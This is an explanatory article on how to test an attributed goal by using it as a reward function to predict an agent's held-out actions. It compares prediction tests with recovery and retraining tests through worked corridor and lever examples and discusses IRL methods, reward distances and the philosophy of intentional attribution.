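# Testing an attributed goal by how well it predicts one agent's behavior

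## What it means to test an attributed goal by prediction

A goal attribution is the claim that a system acts as if it pursued a stated goal, for example that a mouse is after the cheese, that a driver wants to avoid the bridge, or that a chess program is protecting its rook. People often make such claims, mostly to work out what someone or something will do next. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists make them formally by writing the goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, for how much it is worth to the system. An investigator can test a goal in this form by adding an assumption about how the system chooses, using the two to predict its actions, and comparing the predictions with what the system then does.

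Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe a system for which such a check would be useful. They put GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, into small grid mazes and told it to move, one step at a time, to a goal square. Some of the mazes also held a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of those runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. They then built mazes with two equally short routes and placed a key on one. An agent whose only goal was to reach the square would have no reason to favor that route. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

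The attribution "it wants to reach the goal square" accounts for most of what the model does, but "it wants to reach the square, and wants keys a little" might account for more. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and they note that there is no established method for attributing goals reliably. One way to compare the two attributions is to write each as a reward function, use each function to predict moves in mazes that weren't used to frame either attribution, and see which predictions come closer to the moves of the target system, meaning the particular agent under study, here GPT-OSS-20B.

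### States, rewards and policies

A simple example introduces the vocabulary. A mouse is in a corridor of four squares, A to D, with cheese on D. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the mouse's square. The *actions* are a step left and a step right. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state after each action. Here a step right from B always leads to C, but on a slippery floor it might do so only nine times in ten. The *reward* is 1 for stepping onto D, where the run ends, and 0 for anything else. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cheese is worth 1 to a mouse one step away, 0.9 from two steps away and 0.81 from three.

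A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the mouse can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward, γ the discount factor and T the transition probability. The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. From B, a step right puts the mouse one step from the cheese, so Q(B, right) is 0.9. A step left puts it on A, three steps from the cheese, so Q(B, left) is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The best policy is to go right everywhere. The gap between 0.9 and 0.73 measures how much discounted reward the mouse loses by a wrong turn at B, which is useful to a forecaster who expects the mouse to make mistakes and wants to know which ones lose little.

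Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy by trial and error. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or observed behavior. Generally, more than one reward function fits. Even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, because it makes no action better than any other.

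Suppose an investigator records forty runs of the mouse and infers a reward from all of them. If the reward then agrees with those same runs, that may only mean the method had enough freedom to fit them. The remedy is to infer the reward from thirty runs, the *training data*, and keep the other ten as *held-out* behavior.

A forecast consists of probabilities, so it can be compared with held-out behavior using the *log score*, the average logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the action taken. Higher is better. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time. A forecast that gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50. A forecast that assumes no knowledge of the mouse gives each side 0.5 and scores ln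 0.5, or −0.69. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese therefore improves the score by 0.19 per decision. An overconfident forecast that gave the cheese side 0.99 would score −0.93, worse than the even forecast, because the mouse goes the other way one time in five.

MacDermott and colleagues tune the 0.8 to the same behavior they score. This suits their purpose of measuring how goal-directed the mouse is. Testing the attribution would require tuning the 0.8 on some runs and computing the score on others.

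### Recovery, retraining and prediction

Researchers judge inferred rewards in three different ways, and a reward can do well on one and badly on another.

A recovery test compares the inferred reward with the true one. The experimenter has to know the true reward, usually because the agent is a program and the experimenter wrote its reward. The test checks whether the inference method can find a known goal from the behavior that goal produced. Even then, the difference between the two rewards can be hard to interpret. Arora and Doshi point out that rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged, so rewards with very different values can represent the same goal. Rewards that differ at only a few states can also produce quite different behavior.

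A retraining test uses the inferred reward to train a new policy and measures how well that policy does the task. It requires an environment to train in and a standard of success. Arora and Doshi recommend a measure called inverse learning error, the difference in value between the original agent's policy and the new one, both measured under the true reward. The test shows whether the inferred reward is useful for training, which is the right thing to check in much of IRL. In the survey's best-known example, engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced maneuvers. It did not matter whether the pilot would have moved the stick in exactly the same way.

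In a prediction test, the investigator uses the attributed reward to forecast the target system's held-out behavior, then scores the forecast. The test doesn't require knowing the true reward or having a task at which anyone must succeed, so it can work on an ordinary mouse. It does require a record of the mouse's behavior and a *planner*, an assumed rule that turns a reward and beliefs about the world into a policy. The score depends on both the reward and the planner, so the investigator can't tell from a bad score alone which was wrong. Arora and Doshi list a similar measure, the percentage of demonstrated actions that the learned policy matches, but it counts matches on the demonstrations themselves and ignores how probable the forecast made those actions.

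Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, looked for a way to check whether a reward predicts a system's behavior. In a forum comment, Shimi reported finding only one kind of test, in which evaluators who know the true reward train a policy on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it collects. Shimi objected that this shows whether a reward is good for learning to do the task, not whether it predicts "what this specific system will do". In the same comment, Shimi sketched a procedure that mixes policies trained from many starting conditions into one forecast, and asked whether anyone had done something similar.

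People had already used inferred rewards to predict behavior. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell offered IRL as a way to acquire skilled behavior and as a way to ascertain the reward that a natural system is optimizing. Arora and Doshi's survey likewise separates applications that build a capable agent from those that predict another agent, such as predicting taxi routes and pedestrian movements. But Shimi thought the field lacked a standard way of evaluating the predictive applications.

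Economists have done something similar for decades under another name. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with the economic models that infer people's preferences from their choices over time. They find that the mathematics has largely converged, but that economists mainly want to predict behavior under changed conditions, while IRL researchers mainly want to train agents. One of their examples is Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past habits were a poor guide to what a cut would do, so economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what people would do under other rates. The practical advantage of inferring a reward, rather than only recording habits, is that a correct reward should still predict behavior when the habits change.

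### Why prediction should count

The most influential answer to why successful prediction should support a claim about goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The second assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this works reliably and across a wide range of behavior, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and that nothing further has to be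 true of it.

As the philosopher Stephen Stich sums up Dennett's position in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a thing is an intentional system whenever treating it as rational is a useful way to forecast what it does. That sounds much too generous, and Dennett raised the worst case himself. Suppose we say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and tailored its beliefs and desires to fit, so treating it as rational gave us no new predictive power. A well-run prediction test guards against both problems. Using held-out behavior makes it hard to tailor the goal to the answer, and comparing the results with a simple rival forecast ("it will stay where it is") shows whether the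 goal adds anything.

The stance doesn't have to single out one action. Dennett observes that a typical chess position has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit. An opponent who assumes the player is rational often can't name the move but can dismiss most of the others. A log score gives partial credit for narrowing the options in this way. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but Dennett insists that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

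Many philosophers think that this still leaves out what matters. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could behave identically in all actual and counterfactual circumstances, yet differ in their inner processing in a way that makes one intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. Block is writing about intelligence, but the same argument can be made about goals, and Jerry Fodor and others have held that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. No amount of held-out behavior could settle this kind of disagreement, because the two systems would behave the same way in every test.

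Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar objection to behavioral measures such as that of MacDermott and colleagues. They argue that these measures capture how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. They cite work on mice whose brains encoded progress through the structure of a task, so a mouse need not represent the goal explicitly to reach it. A forecast based on a cheese reward might still predict such a mouse's behavior very well.

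Dennett himself answers by separating two empirical claims. The first is that talk of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behavior. The second is that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it. Dennett expects some version of the second claim to prove correct, but thinks one can doubt it without doubting the first. That seems right, and it means that a prediction test is about the pattern in behavior. "Acts as if it pursued the cheese" is a claim about that pattern, so Block's objection doesn't refute it. But given the objection, we can't infer from this claim that there is a cheese-goal inside the mouse.

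Testing the inner claim requires looking inside the agent. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, did this with a language model that writes code. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing) whose output encodes the next step of a programming task before the model begins to write it. When they transplanted that output into a program in another language, the model wrote the same operation in about 87 percent of cases on average. On their account, the model keeps working out the goal afresh by rereading its instructions and comparing them with the code so far, so the goal does not seem to be a standing state in the model. An investigator could correctly predict the model's next step without knowing any of this.

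Inner evidence can also help a forecaster by showing what the system believes about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues used their maze-walking model's activations to decode a rough map of where the model and the goal were. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. So when a forecast fails, the investigator may have identified the right goal but misjudged the system's beliefs.

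### The target system and the people watching it

*Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goal by Bayes' rule from a model of how an agent with each possible goal would plan. Researchers use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some predict what the agent will do, while others predict what goal observers will attribute to it. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum did the second when they compared their model's inferences with human judgments of animated figures. Because the data in such studies are the observers' answers, a close match is evidence about how people read goals into movement, and the figure need not have a goal.

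The two can differ greatly, because people see goals very readily. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even simple patterns of motion give an impression of goal-directedness, and that such attributions can arise from the observer's habits of interpretation rather than from any capacity of the system. Block recalls a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, two hundred lines of BASIC that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father" and "everybody" and giving a stock response to each. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private and asked him to leave the room. Assuming an attentive listener inside the machine might help predict what the secretary would say about the program, but the list of key words would be a better guide to the program's next line.

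## Why a reward that trains a good policy may not predict the system

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two levers. The task reward is 10 for the left lever and 8 for the right, yet the system pulls the right one 70 percent of the time. An investigator could attribute to the system either the task reward or a reward fitted to its choices. The fitting assumes that the system follows a *Boltzmann policy*, in which the ratio of two actions' probabilities is e to the power of beta times the difference in their values. Beta sets how strongly the policy favors higher-valued actions. The observed ratio is 7 to 3, so at a beta of 1 the fitted reward must be higher for the right lever by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

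A policy trained on the task reward always pulls left. It earns 10 every time, which is the maximum, but matches only 30 percent of the system's choices. A policy trained to maximize the fitted reward always pulls right and earns 8. But if the investigator keeps the Boltzmann assumption and uses the fitted reward to forecast, the predicted probability of pulling right is 0.7, which is how often the system pulls right.

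| Reward | Earnings of a policy trained to maximize it | Share of the system's choices that this policy matches | Log score of the Boltzmann forecast at beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 30% | −1.53 |
| Fitted reward | 8 | 70% | −0.61 |

A coin-flip forecast would score −0.69, so the task reward predicts this system worse than chance. Adjusting beta doesn't fix this, because the task reward favors left at every positive beta. The system earns 8.6 on average, and neither trained policy behaves like it.

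The fitted reward shouldn't get too much credit either. With two levers and one adjustable number, it could have been fitted to any frequency, and the scores in the table hold only if the system keeps choosing the same lever 70 percent of the time in new trials. Still, the reward that is better for training predicts the system less accurately, and most of the usual measures would rank it higher.

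### What the usual measures compare

*Expected value difference* requires the experimenter to know the true reward. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the true reward an agent earns with the best policy for the true reward, minus the true reward it earns with the best policy for the estimated reward. If the payoff is the true reward, the difference is 0 for the task reward and 2 for the fitted reward. The calculation doesn't use the system's 70 percent.

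Inverse learning error, the measure that Arora and Doshi recommend, uses the observed agent's own policy, but only through what that policy earns. The system earns 8.6, so the error is 0.6 for the fitted reward and 1.4 for the task reward. Here the reward with the lower error happens to give the better forecast. But if both levers paid 10, every policy would earn the same, and the error would be zero for any reward. A measure based on the reward for reaching the goal quickly likewise can't detect the maze-walking language model's preference for the route with a useless key, because both routes were equally short.

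Arora and Doshi have good reason to compare policies by reward instead of by actions, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin a task while barely changing the count of matching actions. Such an error matters a great deal to someone building a helicopter controller. But a forecaster also has to predict harmless habits, which a reward-based measure doesn't capture.

The most common check is to train a new policy on the inferred reward and see how it performs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this can mislead. A correct reward can fail the check because the training algorithm failed to optimize it. A wrong reward can also pass, for example when a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The new agent goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A is out of reach and the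 agent picks C over B.

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the rewards directly, with a distance called EPIC. Such a distance should ignore differences that don't affect the best policy, such as *potential shaping*, which attaches a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for terms that depend on the start and the end. EPIC first removes any shaping by subtracting averages, then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions and computes the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping or positive scale, and 1 for exactly opposed rewards.

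Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward in place of the other, provided the sample covers the transitions that matter. To show why this condition is needed, they designed a "Mirage" reward that equals the true one except at a remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when they sampled transitions along an expert's path, and 0.397 when they mixed in random movement.

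In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) went further with a family of distances that take the environment's transitions into account. Their procedure removes shaping and differences that average out over the possible next states, rescales both rewards to a standard size, and measures the gap between them. They proved that this gap bounds the worst possible loss from above and below, which EPIC does not do under their definition of loss. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that, in one version, a distance near 0 means two rewards put policies in about the same order, while a distance near 1 means about the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5.

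Both distances compare two rewards without using the target system's actions. In the lever example, both put the fitted reward at distance 1 from the task reward, the maximum. A reward of 10 for left and 9.9 for right is at distance 0 from the task reward, because the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Yet at beta 1, the task reward predicts left 88 percent of the time, while the other reward predicts it only about 52 percent of the time. The size of a preference matters a lot when forecasting an agent that sometimes takes the worse option, even though it makes no difference to what an agent does if it always takes the better one.

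Some studies do compare actions. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021), on games with very many players, reports both expected returns and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and those of the policy derived from the learned reward. In any one state, this divergence is how far the policy's expected log score falls below the best possible score, so it is close to the measure needed for a prediction test. But the researchers computed their experts' behavior from known rewards, using the same kind of choice rule that they later used to derive the policy, whereas nobody can be sure what rule a real animal or person follows.

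### A method with both kinds of result

In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) report action agreement and retraining results for the same method. The method builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains two networks against each other. One network learns to tell an expert's actions from a policy's and supplies the reward. The other is the policy, which learns to make its actions hard to distinguish from the expert's. The hybrid version also trains the policy directly to copy the expert's actions. They applied both versions to two-player limit Texas hold'em, using more than a million recorded decisions by human players.

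Action agreement here is the percentage of visited states in which the policy picks the same action as the expert. The hybrid policy came to agree with the experts faster and more closely than the AIRL policy. New agents trained on each learned reward then played a million simulated tournaments against a standard agent that had learned from the game's payoff. The agent with the hybrid reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, while the agent with the AIRL reward lost 693 thousandths. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin.

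The two results together don't establish that the hybrid reward captures what the human players were after. The action agreement describes a policy that learned partly by copying, so it could be high even if the reward were useless. In a simpler task, Silue and colleagues found that when the policy was trained only by copying, the other network no longer learned a meaningful reward. They also note that the amount of copying that gives the best policy may not give the best reward for training a new agent. The tournament results don't establish it either, because an agent can beat a program while betting quite differently from the people in the database.

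A prediction test on hands kept out of training would address the question directly, but it couldn't check forecasts of when players fold. Players who fold don't show their cards, so the data lack folding decisions.

### Why teaching and explaining come apart

Shaping is the simplest case. The mouse in the four-square corridor gets its only reward on stepping onto D, so a learner that starts at A must reach the cheese by chance before it learns anything. With shaping, Φ can be set to the value of each square under the best policy: 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B, 1 for C, and 0 for D, where the run ends. A step right from B then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9, which is 0, while a step left earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. Every step right earns 0 and every step left immediately earns a negative reward, so a learner needs to look only one step ahead.

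The shaped reward is far better to learn from, but it predicts the same behavior for a mouse that plans all the way to the cheese. The gap between the two action values at B is 0.17 with or without the shaping. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found useful shaping terms by automated search. They trained agents with 64 variants at a time, moved toward the variants that sped up learning, and repeated this for 300 generations. The resulting terms helped the agents, which were simulated walking and hopping robots, learn markedly faster. Faster learning is not evidence that the demonstrator ever received such a bonus.

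Because a learner has limits, it can also do better when trained on something other than the real objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated an animal in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, letting the animal learn by trial and error over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best reward gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and the ideal penalty was small, about 0.04.

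An observer who knew only the fitness function might say that this animal wants food and drinks as a means to eating. While both food and water are available, that attribution would predict its trips to the water fairly well. If someone took the food away, an agent that cared only about eating would have no reason to drink, but an agent pursuing the best reward would keep drinking because thirst lowers its reward by 0.04 per step.

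The effect can be much larger. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird that hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors and can see a worm only when standing on it. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. A bird rewarded only for eating worms ate 0.0000086 per step, hundreds of times fewer than the 0.0060 eaten by a bird moving at random. The best reward they found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the bird had not taken recently, and a bird trained with it ate 0.0745 worms per step. A bird that could keep track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153.

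Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead a bird could plan, this time letting it see the worm. Once it could look eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, the designer's own objective worked as well as any other reward. The best reward for training therefore depends on the learner's limits. The target system may have different limits, which a forecaster has to represent in the planner. Even an agent trained on a given reward may not end up pursuing it.

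For example, developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new answers. The standard measure of its quality is accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that successful training also depends on the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model is likely to give. If those answers all get nearly the same score, training is slow. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold.

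In the experiments, another reward model stood in for human judgment and served as the true reward. A copy of it that ranked every pair identically but squeezed the scores together had an accuracy of 100 percent and a variance of 0.111. A reward model with a variance of 0.630 got only 66 percent of pairs right on the language model's own answers, yet the language model improved faster when trained on it. Across the reward models tested, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those same answers. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward.

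If the preferences come from the target system, the squeezed copy perfectly predicts which of two answers the system will prefer, but it is still a poor reward to train on. Accuracy does matter in Razin and colleagues' account, because long training on an inaccurate reward can lower the true reward. When a developer only picks the highest-scoring of several answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best. They also found that the best reward model for training varied from one language model to another, so a ranking of reward models by how well they train a policy depends partly on which language model is being trained.

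### Learned rewards that fail to teach

Researchers have often judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it, but that policy can do well even when the reward is bad. Gleave and colleagues found this with AIRL in a maze where scores closer to zero are better. The policies trained alongside two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as an agent trained on the true reward, which scored −5.2. New agents trained from scratch on the same two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the paths the original policies took but misleading elsewhere, where an untrained agent spends a lot of its time.

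McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this problem in rewards learned from comparisons between pieces of behavior. With a simulated running robot, more training between rounds of comparisons made the original agent run better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled agent supplies only examples of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. In a small grid world, they rewarded an agent for staying in the inner of two rooms. New agents trained on a reward learned by a single network often did much worse than the original, because the network had assigned high rewards to squares in the outer room that rarely appeared in its training data. Averaging the rewards from five networks removed these failures and left the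 original agent's performance almost unchanged.

Later work found the same weakness in rewards inferred from demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues report that modern methods often recover rewards that can't train a good agent even in the environment where the demonstrations took place. To save time, these methods retrain the policy only a little after each change to the reward, whereas older methods retrained it fully. Keeping data from all earlier policies, averaging several networks and occasionally restarting the policy from scratch improved the recovered rewards considerably. Silue and colleagues found that AIRL's reward for driving a weak car up a hill favored thrusting right so strongly that a new agent never learned to rock back and forth to build momentum.

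The cause of such a failure determines how much it counts against the reward as an explanation. In the grid world, McKinney and colleagues computed the new policy directly from the learned reward, without trial and error. A forecaster would do much the same calculation, so the false rewards in the outer room would also lead the forecaster to predict that the agent leaves a room it actually stays in. But when a new agent fails because its learning algorithm got stuck, the reward may still predict the original agent's behavior well.

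### Choosing the test

McKinney and colleagues defend retraining by arguing that a reward that can't train a new agent hasn't captured the intended behavior. People want learned rewards partly so they can use them later with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent. Skalse and colleagues raise a related objection to testing a reward on recorded data. Good results hold only for situations like those in the data, and an agent that optimizes the reward will seek out others. Both points matter to anyone who plans to build something with a reward, because predicting the lever-puller's choices well doesn't help someone who needs a machine that earns 10.

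Forecasters also sometimes have to compute a new policy. Sapora and colleagues give the example of predicting drivers' routes through a road network. A record of trips to one destination doesn't cover trips to another, but forecasters can infer a reward from the recorded trips and use it to compute routes to the new destination. In a retraining test, the investigator would check how good those routes are. In a prediction test, the investigator would check whether the drivers take them.

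The choice of test should depend on how the reward will be used. Someone who will train an agent on a reward should train several from scratch, under the conditions in which they will work, and measure them against the real objective. To support the claim that an existing system acts as if it pursued the reward, an investigator should use the reward to predict that system's held-out actions and disregard how well a newly trained agent would score. EPIC and STARC can check an inference method with little computation when the true reward is available for comparison. If a reward inferred from drivers will be used both to steer a car and to predict the traffic around it, it needs both a retraining test and a prediction test, because a good result on one can't replace the other.

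## Turning a reward into a forecast of actions

An agent stands in a corridor four squares long, with food one step to its right and water two steps to its left. A run ends when the agent reaches either. Suppose an investigator attributes to the agent a reward of 0.6 for reaching the food and 1 for reaching the water. This reward alone isn't enough to predict which way the agent will go, because a patient agent would walk to the water and an impatient one would take the food.

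With a discount factor of 0.9, a first step left is worth 0.9 and a step right is worth 0.6. A Boltzmann policy with a beta of 2 goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2 × 0.3)), or 0.65. With a discount factor of 0.5, a step left is worth 0.5 and a step right is still worth 0.6, so the probability of going left falls to 0.45. The table shows how the forecast changes when the investigator keeps the reward fixed and varies one other assumption at a time.

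| Assumption changed | Value of a step left | Value of a step right | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (discount factor 0.9, beta 2) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discount: 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Transitions: half of all steps left fail and leave the agent in place | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Beliefs: the agent thinks the water has dried up | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Planner: the agent looks only one step ahead | 0 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
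| Noise: beta 10 instead of 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Even an agent that thinks the water has dried up gets some value from stepping left, because it can turn around and reach the food two steps later than it otherwise would.

### What the investigator has to settle

The investigator can usually measure the transitions, or read them from the code if the environment is a program. Beliefs are harder to determine because nobody can observe them directly. Rawat and Rust describe a common solution in economics, *rational expectations*, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about what follows from each action match the true probabilities. Economists often treat the discount factor as known too.

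Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, drop the assumption that an agent's beliefs are correct. Their simulated agents earn a reward for stopping close enough to where a virtual firefly briefly flashed, and must judge their own movement from noisy cues. They assume that each agent acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong about, for example, how far each movement carries it. They train policies for a range of possible models and rewards, then search for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. The search recovered the agents' true settings about as accurately as the amount of data allowed.

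In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues also separate noise in the agent's senses and movements from what it is trying to avoid. This matters when forecasting behavior under new conditions. Turning on the light should help someone who misses a target because the room is dark, but not someone who misses it because they find reaching for it too much effort.

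Agents with the same goal can have different discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives the example of clinicians who wean patients more or less aggressively. The more aggressive clinicians put more weight on immediate changes in the patient's state, which corresponds to a smaller discount factor. The same reward could therefore lead to different forecasts for two clinicians.

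Beta's meaning depends on the unit of reward. If the investigator doubles every reward, halving beta restores the original forecast. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses utility in multiples of a fixed number of payoff tokens, so that beta means the same thing in every game the models play.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines a planner as any mapping from a problem and a set of parameters to behavior. The parameters can include a utility function, a discount factor and mistaken beliefs about how the world works. The framework also separates how an agent turns observations into beliefs from how it turns beliefs into actions, and allows for bias in both. A forecaster who let all of this vary could fit almost any behavior, so it is better to fix most of it in advance and estimate only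 a few numbers.

### From action values to a frozen forecast

The forecaster starts by solving for the action values, using the same equation as for the mouse and the cheese. The maximum in that equation is the value of being in a state, V(s):

V(s) = max Q(s, a)

A computer can begin with any guess for V, work out Q from V and then V from Q, and repeat until the numbers settle. If the agent's beliefs differ from the facts, the transition probabilities in the equation should be the ones the agent believes. The Boltzmann policy then turns the values into probabilities:

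π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum is over all the actions b available in the state.

Next, the forecaster chooses the beta that makes the training data most probable. If the agent in the corridor went left in 15 of 20 training runs, the best beta is ln 3 divided by 0.3, or about 3.7, because it gives left a probability of 0.75. If the agent went left all 20 times, the best beta is infinite and the forecast gives a step right zero probability, which twenty runs are too few to justify. A prior distribution over beta avoids this problem. The forecaster must not use the held-out runs to choose beta.

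The same approach works for fitting the reward. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward as a weighted sum of features and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the recorded actions. This amounts to maximizing the log score on the training data. But a single best reward can look far more certain than the data justify, so it is safer to keep every plausible reward and weight each by its posterior probability:

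P(R | D) ∝ P(R) Π π(a | s, R)

Here D is the training data, P(R) is the prior probability of the reward, and the product is over the recorded actions. The forecast for a new state averages over the rewards. Statisticians call the result the *posterior predictive distribution*:

P(a | s, D) = Σ P(R | D) π(a | s, R)

Suppose the investigator starts with two equally probable rewards. Both give 0.6 for food, but the first also gives 1 for water and the second gives 0. With the original discount factor and beta, the probability that the agent's first step is left is 0.65 under the first reward and 0.44 under the second. In four training runs, the agent goes left three times and right once. The probability of that sequence is about 0.095 under the first reward and 0.048 under the second, so their posterior probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34. The averaged probability that the agent goes left in the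 next run is 0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.44, or 0.58.

When there are many possible rewards, the full sum is too large to compute, so researchers sample rewards instead. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) derives a predictive distribution for an agent that may have a different subgoal in each state. Even ten states allow ten billion possible assignments of subgoals, so this method also uses samples.

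Finally, the forecaster freezes the forecast by recording the rewards and their weights, the beliefs, the discount factor, the planner and beta before looking at the held-out runs, and changing none of them afterwards. The probabilities may still respond to what the agent does during a run, provided the record includes the rule for updating them. The forecast needs such a rule if the agent is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning, and adds one in which the learner's estimate of the reward approaches the true reward over time.

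### Mistakes the agent has yet to make

The Boltzmann policy allows the agent to err at every step, but the equation for V assumes that it will act perfectly from the next step on. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) removes this inconsistency by averaging future values over the choices that a noisy consumer will make. In the corridor, this lowers the probability of going left from 0.65 to 0.60, because the agent might turn back before it reaches the water.

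The more common alternative replaces the maximum with a *soft value*:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

Rawat and Rust explain this with a model from economics, in which the agent has a whim about each action at each step that the observer can't see. The agent picks the action with the highest total of value and whim. If the whims follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, the agent's choices look to the observer exactly like those of a Boltzmann policy. The soft value includes what the agent can expect to gain from future whims, so it is higher when more choices lie ahead.

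The effect can be large. With soft values, the forecast for the corridor is that the agent goes left 83 percent of the time. A step left is now worth 1.39, more than the water, because eating the food ends the run while going left leads to more choices. Machine learning researchers get the same formula by adding a reward for *entropy*, the unpredictability of the policy. Rawat and Rust remark that it isn't clear why people would care about entropy.

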